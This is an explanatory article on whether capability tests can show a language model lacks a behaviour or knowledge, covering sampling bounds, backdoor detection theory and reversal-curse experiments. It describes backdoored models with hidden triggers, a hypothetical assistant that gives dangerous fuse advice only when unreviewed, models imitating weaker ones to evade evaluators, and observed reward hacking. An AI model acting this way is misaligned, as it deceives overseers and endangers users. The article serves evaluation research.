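# Whether capability tests can show that a language model lacks a behaviour or a piece of knowledge

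## What it means to certify that a model lacks something

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Before a company releases one, its staff usually run capability evaluations, which are tests that score a model's answers or task results to measure what it can do or knows. A model that finds a real flaw in a piece of software can find at least that one. Failure is harder to interpret, because the model may be unable to do the task, the tester may have put the question badly, or the model may do the task only in circumstances that the test left out. Yet companies and regulators often want assurance that a model lacks something, for example that it does not know how to make a nerve agent or that it will not deceive its users.

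### How a model learns and what a benchmark records

The program is a neural network, a very large number of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers set the weights. In pre-training, the model works through billions or trillions of examples, and when it makes mistakes an algorithm adjusts the weights so that it does a little better. The model picks up the facts of chemistry and the rules of French while predicting text, without anyone writing them in. They end up spread across the same weights, so an inspector has no list of contents to read. The resulting base model continues text well but makes a poor assistant. Developers then fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller set of examples. They may give it good answers to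 imitate, or reward the outputs they like and penalise the others. Fine-tuning costs much less than pre-training, and it can change how a model behaves while leaving most of what it learned earlier in place.

The commonest capability evaluation is the question-and-answer benchmark. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, take such tests apart into their elements, and for a simple quiz the sequence runs roughly like this. The tester slots a question into a fixed prompt, perhaps with an instruction to reply with a single letter. The model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, software draws one according to those probabilities, and the two steps repeat until the answer is complete. Because of the draw, the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. A grader (a person, a script that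 looks for the right string, or a second model) then marks the answer 1 or 0. With $n$ questions and grades $g_1, \dots, g_n$, the score is the average:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i$$

A test score applies only to the questions, prompt, settings and grader used. A score of 0 on a single question is even weaker evidence that the model lacks an ability, because the failure may have other causes. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) mentions unstable generation, ambiguous wording and a fault in the answer-reading script.

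### Knowledge, abilities and dispositions

Someone who says that a model "lacks" something may mean a piece of knowledge, such as the melting point of tin, an ability, such as translating a contract, or a disposition. A disposition is a learned tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, whether or not those conditions occur in a test. Many researchers call this a "propensity".

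Abilities and dispositions differ even in their mathematics, as Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, show. Test theory has a standard formula for the chance that someone of ability $\theta$ gets an item of difficulty $b$ right:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

Here $a$ sets how sharply the chance rises around $b$. More ability never lowers that chance. But a model can have too much or too little of a tendency, so for tendencies they replace the rising curve with one that rises and then falls. One of their examples offers a choice between $10 for certain, $30 with 50% probability and $500 with 1% probability. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5. A reckless model takes the $500 gamble and a timid one takes the certain $10. Both fail the item, though both may be able to calculate the expected values. The team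 predicted models' performance on tasks better by using ability and tendency together than by using either alone.

A single quiz can miss all of these. Suppose a firm sells an assistant that answers questions about home wiring. During fine-tuning, the assistant has learned to give careless advice when the prompt mentions that nobody reviews its replies. It then tells people whose fuse keeps blowing to bridge it with kitchen foil. Otherwise, it tells them to call an electrician. The firm tests it on 500 wiring questions, and every prompt opens with a line saying that a qualified electrician will check the answers. The assistant gets 497 right and never mentions foil.

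Someone at the firm now writes that the assistant does not know the foil trick, could not talk a customer through it and has no tendency to recommend it. All three claims are false. Doubling the number of questions would not have helped, because the chance of seeing the foil advice was zero on every question. A direct question about foil might have revealed the knowledge, and a request for step-by-step instructions might have revealed the ability, but neither would necessarily have revealed the tendency. Someone had to think of the sentence about reviews, or come across it by chance, to see that.

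That sentence is a *trigger*, a feature of the input that switches a learned behaviour on. If somebody trains a behaviour into a model so that it appears only when a trigger is present, the behaviour is a *backdoor*. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, imagine models that suddenly misbehave on meeting the string "1938yz", which no quiz would contain by chance. To find out whether a search method can catch such things, researchers need models where they already know the answer, so they build *model organisms*: models that they deliberately train to have a known flaw. (Biologists use the term for fruit flies and mice.)

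### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists had terms for misleading failures long before language models existed. In 1965, Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, what a person does with it on a given occasion. A student can pass an exam without competence by cheating, or fail despite having it because they panic. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, adapt the distinction to machines. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They complain that researchers who study language models apply the distinction almost only to successes, to warn that a high score may not reflect competence, and rarely to failures.

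A model can fail a test even when it has the ability being tested. In one experiment, researchers wanted to know whether models track grammatical agreement. They could ask the model which of two sentences is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", or compare the probabilities it assigns to the two strings. Comparing probabilities often gave better results, because answering a question *about* grammar requires more than knowing the grammar. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, suggest that if the distinction between competence and performance applies to models at all, the probabilities are the natural place to look for competence, and the prompted answers are performance. In another case, humans had beaten models on deeply nested sentences, but only the humans had received instructions and training.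 Given a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the humans or better. A third case involves an experimental model that can repeat an internal processing step as often as the tester allows. It had to complete a sentence about someone who puts glow sticks in jars and needs larger jars because something was too big. With the same weights, it favoured "jars" after few repetitions and settled on the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more.

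Such efforts are called *elicitation*, which means anything a tester does to bring out what a model can do or tends to do, by prompting, sampling, tools or further training. Nobody knows when elicitation has reached "ideal conditions", so a determined advocate can blame every failure on the conditions. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) offers a more usable distinction. An ability is latent if prompting or steering (adjusting the model's internal signals while it runs) brings it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. Even this distinction is hard to apply in practice, because a short course of training may bring out an existing skill or teach a new one.

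The vocabulary of underperformance fits dispositions badly. The wiring assistant behaved in its test exactly as it does under those conditions, so it did not underperform. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) makes the more general point that outputs under the conditions a tester happened to sample are not enough to identify the disposition that produced them.

### Evidence of absence and certification of absence

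None of this makes a clean result worthless. How much it is worth depends on the test's *sensitivity*, the probability that the test detects the thing when it is there. Suppose a tester starts with a probability $p$ that a model has some hidden behaviour, the test has sensitivity $s$, and it never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the probability that the behaviour is there after all is

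$$P(\text{present} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)}$$

If the probability that a behaviour is present starts at 10%, a negative result on a test with 80% sensitivity lowers it to about 2.2%, and a negative result on a test with 10% sensitivity lowers it only to 9.1%. The firm's wiring quiz had zero sensitivity to the foil habit, so 500 answers that never mentioned foil did not change the probability.

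Evidence of absence is anything that lowers the probability that a model has a given behaviour, ability or piece of knowledge. To *certify* absence is to justify the claim that the model lacks it, with a stated error rate and scope. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives an example, for an invented company called RobotCorp, that specifies the system, outcome, period and probability: the probability that its coding agent will cause unacceptable harm over the next three months is less than 1 in 10,000. If a tester again started from a 10% chance that a hidden behaviour is present and wanted to lower it to 1 in 10,000, the test would need a sensitivity above 99.9%. The tester would also need grounds for believing that sensitivity figure, which in practice means trials on model organisms whose flaws resemble the real ones closely enough.

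Such numbers are hard to obtain. Outside reviewers of a safety argument that Google DeepMind had published for one of its models tried to work out formally how strongly the test results supported each claim. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the exercise imposed useful discipline on the two people who did it, but that its outputs were "not directly useful".

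### Can enough testing show inability?

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can set lower bounds on what a model can do but not upper bounds, because there is no principled way to tell whether a tester has elicited everything the model can do. Their strongest example is from computer security. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a class of memory flaws in the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding (software around the model that supplies tools and organises its work), and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. They add that a model that narrowly fails at each part of a dangerous task may learn what it is missing from material in its prompt.

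They allow an exception in principle. If the worry is human misuse, a tester only needs to be better than the likely attackers at drawing out the model's abilities, though they doubt that current testers meet even that standard. But a model acting on its own might use abilities that no human has found. They consider dispositions even harder to certify, because giving a model an apparently unobserved chance to misbehave can reveal bad behaviour but can't rule it out.

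Their example shows only that one early test was bad at eliciting what the model could do, which is somewhat less than they conclude. A test known to have high sensitivity would give strong evidence of inability, so their argument depends on the fact that nobody knows how sensitive the tests are. By October 2026, Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, could call it a commonplace that tests give only lower bounds on capability, and added a formal argument. A model that can make every distinction its evaluator can make can also pretend to be no more discerning than the evaluator, and no behavioural test detects an exact imitation of a weaker model. A claim of inability based on behaviour alone therefore assumes that the model cooperates.

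People who write safety cases are more hopeful. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) reports that the British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965. An *inability argument* is a safety case based on the claim that the model is too weak to cause a given harm, even with every restriction removed. If that claim is true, nobody has to establish how the model tends to behave. Clymer and colleagues set out the steps: list the ways the model could cause the harm, devise safe stand-in tasks that a model capable of the harm should be able to do, fine-tune the model on human demonstrations of those tasks, and check whether it still fails. They concede that fine-tuning can fail to bring out an ability, for instance because the model would solve the task differently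 from the demonstrators, and that when it works is poorly understood. They therefore ask for a margin of safety, with the model also failing at much easier versions of the task.

For hacking skills, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, describe the most demanding standard of elicitation as repeated improvement of prompts, tools and fine-tuning until no spurious failures remain and returns diminish. But they keep their risk threshold qualitative because, they argue, nobody can yet reliably evaluate a numerical one. Such an argument has a defined scope but no error rate, so it falls short of certification. Much of the disagreement with Barnett and Thiergart is about the size of the margin between a model's measured ability and the risk threshold. A jump from 5% to 71% through scaffolding alone would exceed a small margin, but few people would worry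 about GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, however good the scaffolding.

Others think the evidence has to come from somewhere besides the model's answers. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) distinguish three kinds of access an auditor can have. With *black-box access*, the auditor chooses inputs and sees outputs. With *white-box access*, the auditor can also fine-tune the model and see its weights and activations, the signals inside the network as it processes a prompt. *Outside-the-box access* covers training data, documentation and the developer's own findings. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing as the minimum for any audit because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system. Casper and colleagues reply, in effect, that there are too many possible inputs to test and that typical test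 sets omit the ones that trigger backdoors.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) make the strongest version of this argument in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. A model that hides a property during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had it, so better elicitation cannot rule out hidden objectives or deception. They accept that behavioural tests are enough to show that a model has an ability, and often enough to establish narrow limits on what it can do. For other claims, they want evidence from inside the model, such as *probes*, simple classifiers that researchers train on a model's activations to detect a property. They also admit that these methods are not yet mature enough to be relied on alone. Mahran's argument applies to probes as well, because a probe that cannot distinguish two internal states cannot show that the model is in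 the harmless one.

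## What a clean test result can prove mathematically

### How many tests it takes to hit a trigger

Suppose a model misbehaves whenever its prompt contains a certain trigger, and the trigger turns up in a share $\varepsilon$ of the inputs that a tester draws from. A single random test misses it with probability $1-\varepsilon$. If the draws are independent, the chance that $m$ tests all miss it is

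$$(1-\varepsilon)^m \approx e^{-m\varepsilon}$$

A tester who will accept a chance $\eta$ of missing the trigger sets $e^{-m\varepsilon}=\eta$ and solves for the number of tests:

$$m \approx \frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{\varepsilon}$$

If one input in 100,000 triggers the behaviour ($\varepsilon = 0.00001$), 10,000 tests will miss it about 90% of the time. A tester needs about 300,000 tests to catch it with 95% probability and about 460,000 for 99%. That increase in confidence takes only about 50% more tests, but a trigger ten times as rare takes ten times as many.

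The formula also shows that after $m$ tests with no misbehaviour, a tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below about $3/m$, because $\ln 20$ is close to 3. Ten thousand clean tests therefore support the claim that the rate is below 0.03%. That claim counts as a certificate because it has an error rate and a scope, but a service that answers a million prompts a day could stay under 0.03% and still give nearly 300 bad answers daily.

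All of this assumes that the model misbehaves every time it meets the trigger and that the grader always notices. If a trigger leads to misbehaviour that the grader notices only one time in ten, the tester needs ten times as many tests. Real models can be far less regular. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small open models with safety training. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most probable next piece of text. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Microsoft's Phi-4 had roughly a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer, but the worst of 25 ordinary paraphrases raised that chance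 to 19%.

### The bound covers only the inputs that the tester samples

In the wiring firm's quiz, every prompt included a promise that an electrician would check the answers, so $\varepsilon$ was zero and no number of tests would have been enough. The formula does not connect the share of triggers among test inputs to their share in real use. The obvious fix is to draw the tests from real use.

OpenAI has tried this on a large scale. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the team ran the same graders on real traffic and compared the results. Across 60 pairs of behaviour and release, the forecasts were generally within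 a factor of two to five of the real rates, with a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For GPT-5.4, though, the forecasts scored no better overall than a forecast that assumed no change from the previous model. The simulation did better on behaviours whose rates had changed by half or more.

The worst miss for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training rewards that had appeared in GPT-5.1. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. The team concluded that users' prompts had changed too little to explain the gap, and attributed most of it to differences between the simulated setting and the real one, such as tools that behaved differently. Even real prompts therefore only approximated the distribution of situations the model met in use. The team also registered in advance the lowest rate at which they would count a new misbehaviour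 as detectable, about 0.003%. By the formula above, a sample of 100,000 replies would have a 95% chance of containing at least one case of a behaviour that occurred at that rate. The sample excluded business customers, API use and conversations with attached files, so a clean result would not have been evidence about any of those.

### Srivastava's bounds on what a tester can estimate

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, turns the gap between testing and use into a theorem. A model has a hidden switch that is on for at most a share $\varepsilon$ of test inputs and at least a share $\delta$ of deployment inputs. While the switch is off, the model's outputs are identical to those of a safe model. Each output has a loss between 0 (harmless) and 1, and $L$ is the difference in average loss between the switch being on and off. A passive tester runs $m$ random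 tests and then estimates the deployment risk, which is the average loss in real use. Whatever method the tester uses, in the worse of the two cases (safe model or unsafe one)

$$\text{expected error} \;\ge\; \frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

The reasoning is short. The true risks of the two models differ by at least $\delta L$. With probability $(1-\varepsilon)^m$ no test hits the trigger, and then both models have produced the same transcript, so a single estimate has to serve for both. The best compromise is halfway between, which is wrong by half the gap either way. (That argument actually gives a 2 in the denominator, so the published bound has some slack.)

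Suppose the trigger appears in one in 100,000 test prompts but one in five customer prompts, and every triggered answer has the maximum loss. After 10,000 tests, the bound is $0.2/4 \times 0.905$, or about 0.045. The tester's estimate of the risk is off by at least 4.5 percentage points on average in the worse of the two cases, a safe model or an unsafe one. A tester who reports zero risk is off by 20 points if the model is unsafe.

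The bound for an adaptive tester, who chooses each prompt in the light of earlier replies, is much weaker. Here Srivastava scatters the triggers at random over all possible inputs, so that no reply gives a hint about where to look next. The result is

$$\text{expected error} \;\ge\; \frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1-m\varepsilon)$$

The large $\delta$ is gone, because triggers scattered at random are on average as rare in deployment as in testing. With the same $\varepsilon$, $m$ and $L$ as before, the bound drops from 0.045 to about 0.000002, so the danger that the tester can't find is very small.

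Srivastava has to make two assumptions to bring back a large gap: that someone at deployment holds a secret key for producing trigger inputs, and that the tester cannot run the model's internal check for them. Then, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no feasible amount of black-box testing helps. This setup is a fair model of a saboteur with an accomplice among the users, but it fits the wiring assistant badly, because a suspicious tester might well think to ask what happens when nobody reviews the replies. Srivastava says that these are worst-case constructions and that the bounds don't imply that typical trained models contain such switches. However, researchers have deliberately trained models that behave roughly this way.

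Srivastava's way out is a white-box evaluator with a probe that reads the switch. Let $\alpha_1$ be the share of triggered inputs that the probe flags and $\alpha_0$ the share of ordinary inputs that it correctly leaves alone, and let $\gamma = \alpha_0+\alpha_1-1$, which is 0 for guesswork and 1 for a perfect probe. To estimate the risk to within $\varepsilon_R$, with a chance of failure of at most $\eta$, the theorem asks for

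$$m \;\ge\; \frac{18}{\gamma^2\varepsilon_R^2}\,\ln\frac{12}{\eta}$$

samples from deployment and as many from the test distribution. The trigger's rarity has dropped out of the formula, which looks like an escape from the sampling problem.

Srivastava's result avoids the difficulty mostly by assuming that the evaluator has samples from deployment, the lack of which was the whole difficulty. Anyone who has those samples can run the model on them, grade the outputs and take the average, without a probe. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result that Srivastava's proof also relies on, the plain average needs $\ln(2/\eta)/(2\varepsilon_R^2)$ samples, or 738 for an estimate within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence. With a probe that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input, Srivastava's formula requires about 62,000 samples of each kind.

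The evaluator must also know the probe's error rates, and measuring how often it catches triggered inputs requires a set of triggered inputs. The proof also contains a mistake that matters when triggers are rare. Srivastava corrects for the probe's errors by combining the average losses on flagged and unflagged inputs, with weights that don't account for how common triggers are. Suppose that triggers make up 1% of the inputs and always cause a loss of 1, while ordinary inputs cause none. With the same 90% probe, the "corrected" loss on triggered inputs is then about 0.09 when it should be 1. A probe could still be useful where grading is slow or expensive, or where the harm appears only long after the answer, but the theorem doesn't establish that. The passive bound is the better-supported part of the paper.

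### Examinees that see more than their examiner

Srivastava's tester fails because they never encounter the trigger. Mahran's partition theory concerns a tester who can try every input and still not learn what the model is capable of. The theory describes every agent as sorting inputs into groups, which together form its partition, and being unable to tell apart the inputs within a group. Its one axiom is that an input affects an agent's reply only through the group it falls into.

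In Mahran's worked example, a judge works with short written solutions. Each has valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9, so there are twenty possible solutions. The judge reads only the final answer, so it can tell apart only ten kinds. In the "echo test", the judge sends a solution, and the examinee passes if it sends back anything the judge cannot distinguish from the original.

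An examinee that reads both the reasoning and the answer can ignore the reasoning and still pass all twenty rounds by replying each time with valid reasoning and the original answer. An examinee that reads only the answer can send the same replies. A pass therefore proves that the examinee can tell the ten answers apart, but not that it can tell anything else apart.

Suppose an examinee misreads every 8 as a 3. A solution ending in 8 and its twin ending in 3 are the same input to it, so it must give both the same reply, and one reply can't match both. Although an agent can ignore a distinction it draws, it can't act on one it doesn't draw, so the examinee can't avoid failing if the judge tries the pair.

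Suppose a colleague who reads the reasoning joins the judge. A cooperative examinee can now show that it reads the reasoning too. An examinee that wants to hide this behaves as before and fails on every flawed solution, just like one that reads only the answer. A pass now proves more, but the panel still can't tell whether an examinee that fails is hiding an ability or lacks it. In the original test, a detector that treated failure as a sign of hiding would have flagged the honest examinee that misreads its 8s and cleared the one that was hiding something.

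The axiom requires the same input to get the same reply every time, but a language model normally draws its answers at random. Mahran handles this by counting the random seed as part of the input. If the tester can't hold the seed fixed, an examinee that confuses 3 with 8 can pass both halves of the pair by luck, with probability at most $1/4$, or at most $4^{-m}$ if the judge tries each half $m$ times. The theory doesn't cover a model that keeps notes from one test to the next.

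The largest omission is probably computation. Mahran proves that a suitable set of replies exists, but the model still has to work out what they are. To pass for a particular weaker model, it would have to predict that model's mistakes, question by question. If it predicts them wrongly, it will look like some other honest model, unless the tester has an independent idea of how honest weak models fail.

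The theory's result about exposing coarse examinees rarely applies to language models, because most of them can copy a prompt back word for word, and any system that can do this counts as distinguishing every input. When such a model gets an answer wrong, the cause is a lack of competence, which the partition doesn't measure.

### How far a clean result should move a belief

These theorems are about worst cases, and a tester need not treat the worst case as certain. A clean result is still evidence that the behaviour is absent, and the evidence is stronger when the test's sensitivity $s$ is higher. If $s$ is 50%, a clean result lowers the probability that the behaviour is present from 10% to 5.3%.

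For random tests, the sampling bound gives that sensitivity as $s = 1-(1-\varepsilon)^m$. If a trigger occurs in one input per 100,000, a set of 10,000 tests has a sensitivity of 9.5%, and a clean result lowers the probability that the model has the trigger from 10% to 9.1%. A clean result on 300,000 tests lowers it from 10% to about 0.5%.

That last figure holds only if the trigger occurs among the test inputs. If the tester thinks there is an even chance that it doesn't, the sensitivity can't exceed 50% and the probability can't fall below 5.3%, whether the tester runs 300,000 tests or 300 million. A further test helps only if it might catch what the earlier ones missed. Two independent tests, each with 50% sensitivity, would bring the probability down to 2.7%, but a second test that misses the same cases as the first would leave it at 5.3%.

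The same arithmetic applies to Mahran's perfect imitator, which behavioural tests cannot detect. If a tester thinks there is a 1% chance of facing one, testing can remove their other suspicions, but that 1% will remain. To certify a risk of 1 in 10,000, the tester would need a reason other than the test results to think perfect imitation is that unlikely.

### Forecasting behaviour that is too rare to sample

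Plain sampling soon becomes impractical at the low rates that matter for a widely used model. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$, and at the lower end the sampling bound requires three billion tests. Several groups have therefore tried to infer the rate of a rare behaviour from a much smaller sample.

The best-known attempt came from Anthropic. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from a query's elicitation probability $p$, the chance that a random answer to it shows the behaviour. This number carries more information than a single pass or fail, because a query that has never yet produced a bad answer may still have a 1% chance of producing one. They convert each $p$ to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises as $p$ does. Extreme value theory,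 the branch of statistics that deals with record highs, suggests that far enough up the scale the scores thin out in a regular way:

$$\ln P(\text{score} > \psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it. To forecast the worst of $n$ deployment queries, they read off the score that only one query in $n$ should exceed.

They tried it on requests to Claude models for dangerous chemical and biological instructions, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each of 19 substances. When they forecast the worst of 90,000 queries from a sample of 900, they came within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all sample sizes and models, they came that close in 72% of cases. Their forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve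 to all the scores.

The average error was large, though, at 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the forecasts that missed were off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Most of these experiments also measured only the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, which is narrower than harm. A smaller trial sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted when the worst query would have more than a 50% chance of producing that keyword.

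Angell and colleagues set out to remove the reliance on fixed sentences. They steer the model's internal signals to make an unsafe version of it, sample answers from that version, and count each harmful answer in proportion to how likely the original model was to give it:

$$\hat{P}(\text{harm}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{unsafe}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_k$ are the sampled answers, and $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. This method needs a tenth to a twentieth as many samples as brute force, and 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. It requires access to the model's weights.

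A tester without access to a model's weights can estimate the probability of a rare event by breaking it into stages. If one response in ten is fairly bad, one in ten of those is worse, and so on through five stages, the final event has a probability of 1 in 100,000. Each stage is common enough to estimate from a modest sample. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) do this for runaway length and endless repetition in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, sometimes with as few as 200 queries. They generate their prompts using a mathematical recipe built on a second model's vocabulary, and warn that the resulting probabilities are for comparing models under that recipe and do not estimate how often users will see the behaviour.

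These methods all rely on a quantity that varies gradually. Response length does, and a request that a model nearly always refuses may still have a measurable chance of getting through. A behaviour with a sharp trigger gives no such gradual signal. On ordinary prompts the wiring assistant has practically no chance of mentioning foil, so its ten highest scores would give no hint of what it does when nobody reviews its replies. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and they didn't study what happens when the distributions differ. Their forecasts correct for the larger number of queries in deployment, but they can't correct for a test that leaves out the kind of query that triggers the behaviour.

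### Finding a backdoor and recognising its trigger

Searching for the trigger directly may not work either. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022 that, on standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant backdoors in some kinds of model that no efficient procedure can find, even with the weights in hand. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, take that result as given and ask for something easier. A defender is shown one particular input and has to decide whether it is the trigger. They set this up as a game about functions that answer yes or no:

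1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an ordinary function $f$.
2. A random draw from that distribution fixes the trigger $x^*$.
3. The attacker builds a function $f^*$ that disagrees with $f$ at $x^*$ and on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with $x^*$, sees the function's full description, and must say which pair it is.

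A defender with unlimited computing power wins almost every time if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$. Here $d$ is the VC dimension of the class of functions the attacker may use, which measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no.

To win, the defender learns a substitute for the suspect function from its answers on a batch of random inputs, then uses the substitute to predict what a normal function of that class would answer on the input in question. The batch must be small enough that it probably contains no input where the backdoor shows, but the proof still allows up to a one-in-five chance that it does. The defender therefore repeats the prediction with many fresh batches and takes the majority answer. If this differs from the function's actual answer, the input is probably the trigger.

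A small $\varepsilon$ therefore makes a tester unlikely to find the trigger by chance. But it helps a defender who already has the suspect input, because a function that departs from its normal pattern in only a few places is unusual in a way the defender can detect.

Whether a defence is possible also depends on the defender's computing power. If an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, then an efficient defence exists for that class. For decision trees of moderate size, with all inputs equally likely, the defence takes very little computation. The defender follows the input down the tree and flags it if the path is unusually long, since a backdoor that affects few inputs must be at the end of a long path. But for general circuits of moderate size (networks of logic gates, which can represent practically any feasible computation), Christiano and colleagues prove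 that no efficient defence exists, again under cryptographic assumptions.

A large language model looks more like a general circuit than like a small decision tree. The VC dimension of a neural network also tends to grow with its number of weights, so for a model with billions of weights the guarantee would cover only backdoors that affect less than about one input in billions. The guarantee also requires the trigger to be chosen at random, whereas real attackers pick their own. An attacker could pick a trigger for which the original and the altered function are interchangeable, and the defender could then only guess. Even where the defence works, it screens inputs as they arrive, so a developer could use it to block a trigger while the model is in use, but not to certify beforehand that the model has none.

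## Training experiments on facts asked in reverse

Somebody deliberately planted the hidden switches and backdoors in these theorems, but ordinary training can also leave a model with knowledge that a sensible test misses. Researchers can study this closely by teaching a model an invented fact, so that they know its exact wording in the training text, and then seeing which questions bring it out.

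In a *reversal failure*, a model trained on "A is B" can't give A when asked about B. The model may have failed at *encoding*, which is storing the fact in its weights, or at *recall*, which is producing the fact when asked. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, gave the problem its usual name and ran the experiments that later work builds on.

### Invented people and real celebrities

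Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 invent the facts so that they would be new. They then fine-tuned OpenAI's older GPT-3 on 30 facts that put the name first, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and 30 others that put the description first. Each of these facts came in 30 paraphrases, all in the same order. A third set of facts appeared in both orders, so that the model could learn that such sentences can be reversed.

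The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, was tested on new questions that kept the trained order. It produced the right name 96.7% of the time when given a description from the description-first set, and the right description 50.0% of the time when given a name from the name-first set. The second score is lower partly because a description is harder to reproduce word for word. When the questions reversed the trained order, the scores were 0.1% for the description-first set and 0.0% for the name-first set.

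A model might fail to produce a name and still assign it a higher probability than the alternatives. The team therefore compared the probability of the right name with that of a random name from the same data. They found no significant difference in any of twelve fine-tuned models of four sizes. In eleven of the twelve, the right name was on average slightly less probable. Training on a larger set of 40,000 documents didn't help, and neither did changing the training settings or switching to Meta's Llama.

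The same thing happened with instructions. The team trained Llama models on 1,100 rules about how to answer particular questions, added worked examples for 1,000 of them, and tested the models on the 100 without examples. The models followed more than 80% of these when the rules had the form "Answer this question with that answer", but fewer than 7% when the rules mentioned the answer before the question, and the team attributed even those to chance.

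Another experiment tested GPT-4 on real celebrities and their parents. The model could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, which gave the team 1,573 parent-child pairs. When given the parent, it named the celebrity for only 33% of the pairs, even with ten tries at each. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but it couldn't name him when asked who her son is.

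This result is only suggestive. The team didn't know what was in GPT-4's training text, so they couldn't show that it contained these facts in one order only. The score also depended on the prompt. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to withhold information about private individuals, though Llama models without that training showed the same gap. An obscure parent's name may also be a weaker cue than a film star's.

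GPT-3 models of every size reversed a fact almost perfectly when the prompt contained it and three worked examples. They failed only when they had to get the fact from their weights.

### Why next-word training strengthens one direction

The cause is easiest to see in a model small enough to write down. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, analyse one that sees a single word $x$ and predicts the next word $y$. In its simplest form, the model is a table of scores $\Theta$, with a row for each current word and a column for each possible next word. It turns a row of scores into probabilities:

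$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\Theta_{xy}}}{\sum_v e^{\Theta_{xv}}}$$

Training on "$x$, then $y$" adjusts the scores so that $y$ becomes more probable after $x$. With a step of size $\eta$, the score for each word $v$ changes by

$$\Delta\Theta_{xv} = \eta\,\big(\mathbf{1}[v=y] - p(v \mid x)\big)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[v=y]$ is 1 for the word that really came next and 0 for every other word. All the scores that change are in the row for $x$.

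A simplified version of the fact about Daphne Barrington is "Barrington Journey", in a language with only four words: Barrington, Journey, Hawthorne and Melodies. All scores start at 0, so each word has a 25% chance of coming next. One training step of size 1 raises the score for "Journey" in the "Barrington" row by 0.75 and lowers the other three scores in that row by 0.25 each.

| | Before training | After one step | After many steps |
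|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of "Journey" after "Barrington" | 25% | 48% | nearly 100% |
| Chance of "Barrington" after "Journey" | 25% | 25% | 25% |

To say who directed the work, the model has to start from "Journey". The "Journey" row still contains four zeros, so the right name is as probable as any other word. Berglund and colleagues saw the same pattern in GPT-3's probabilities.

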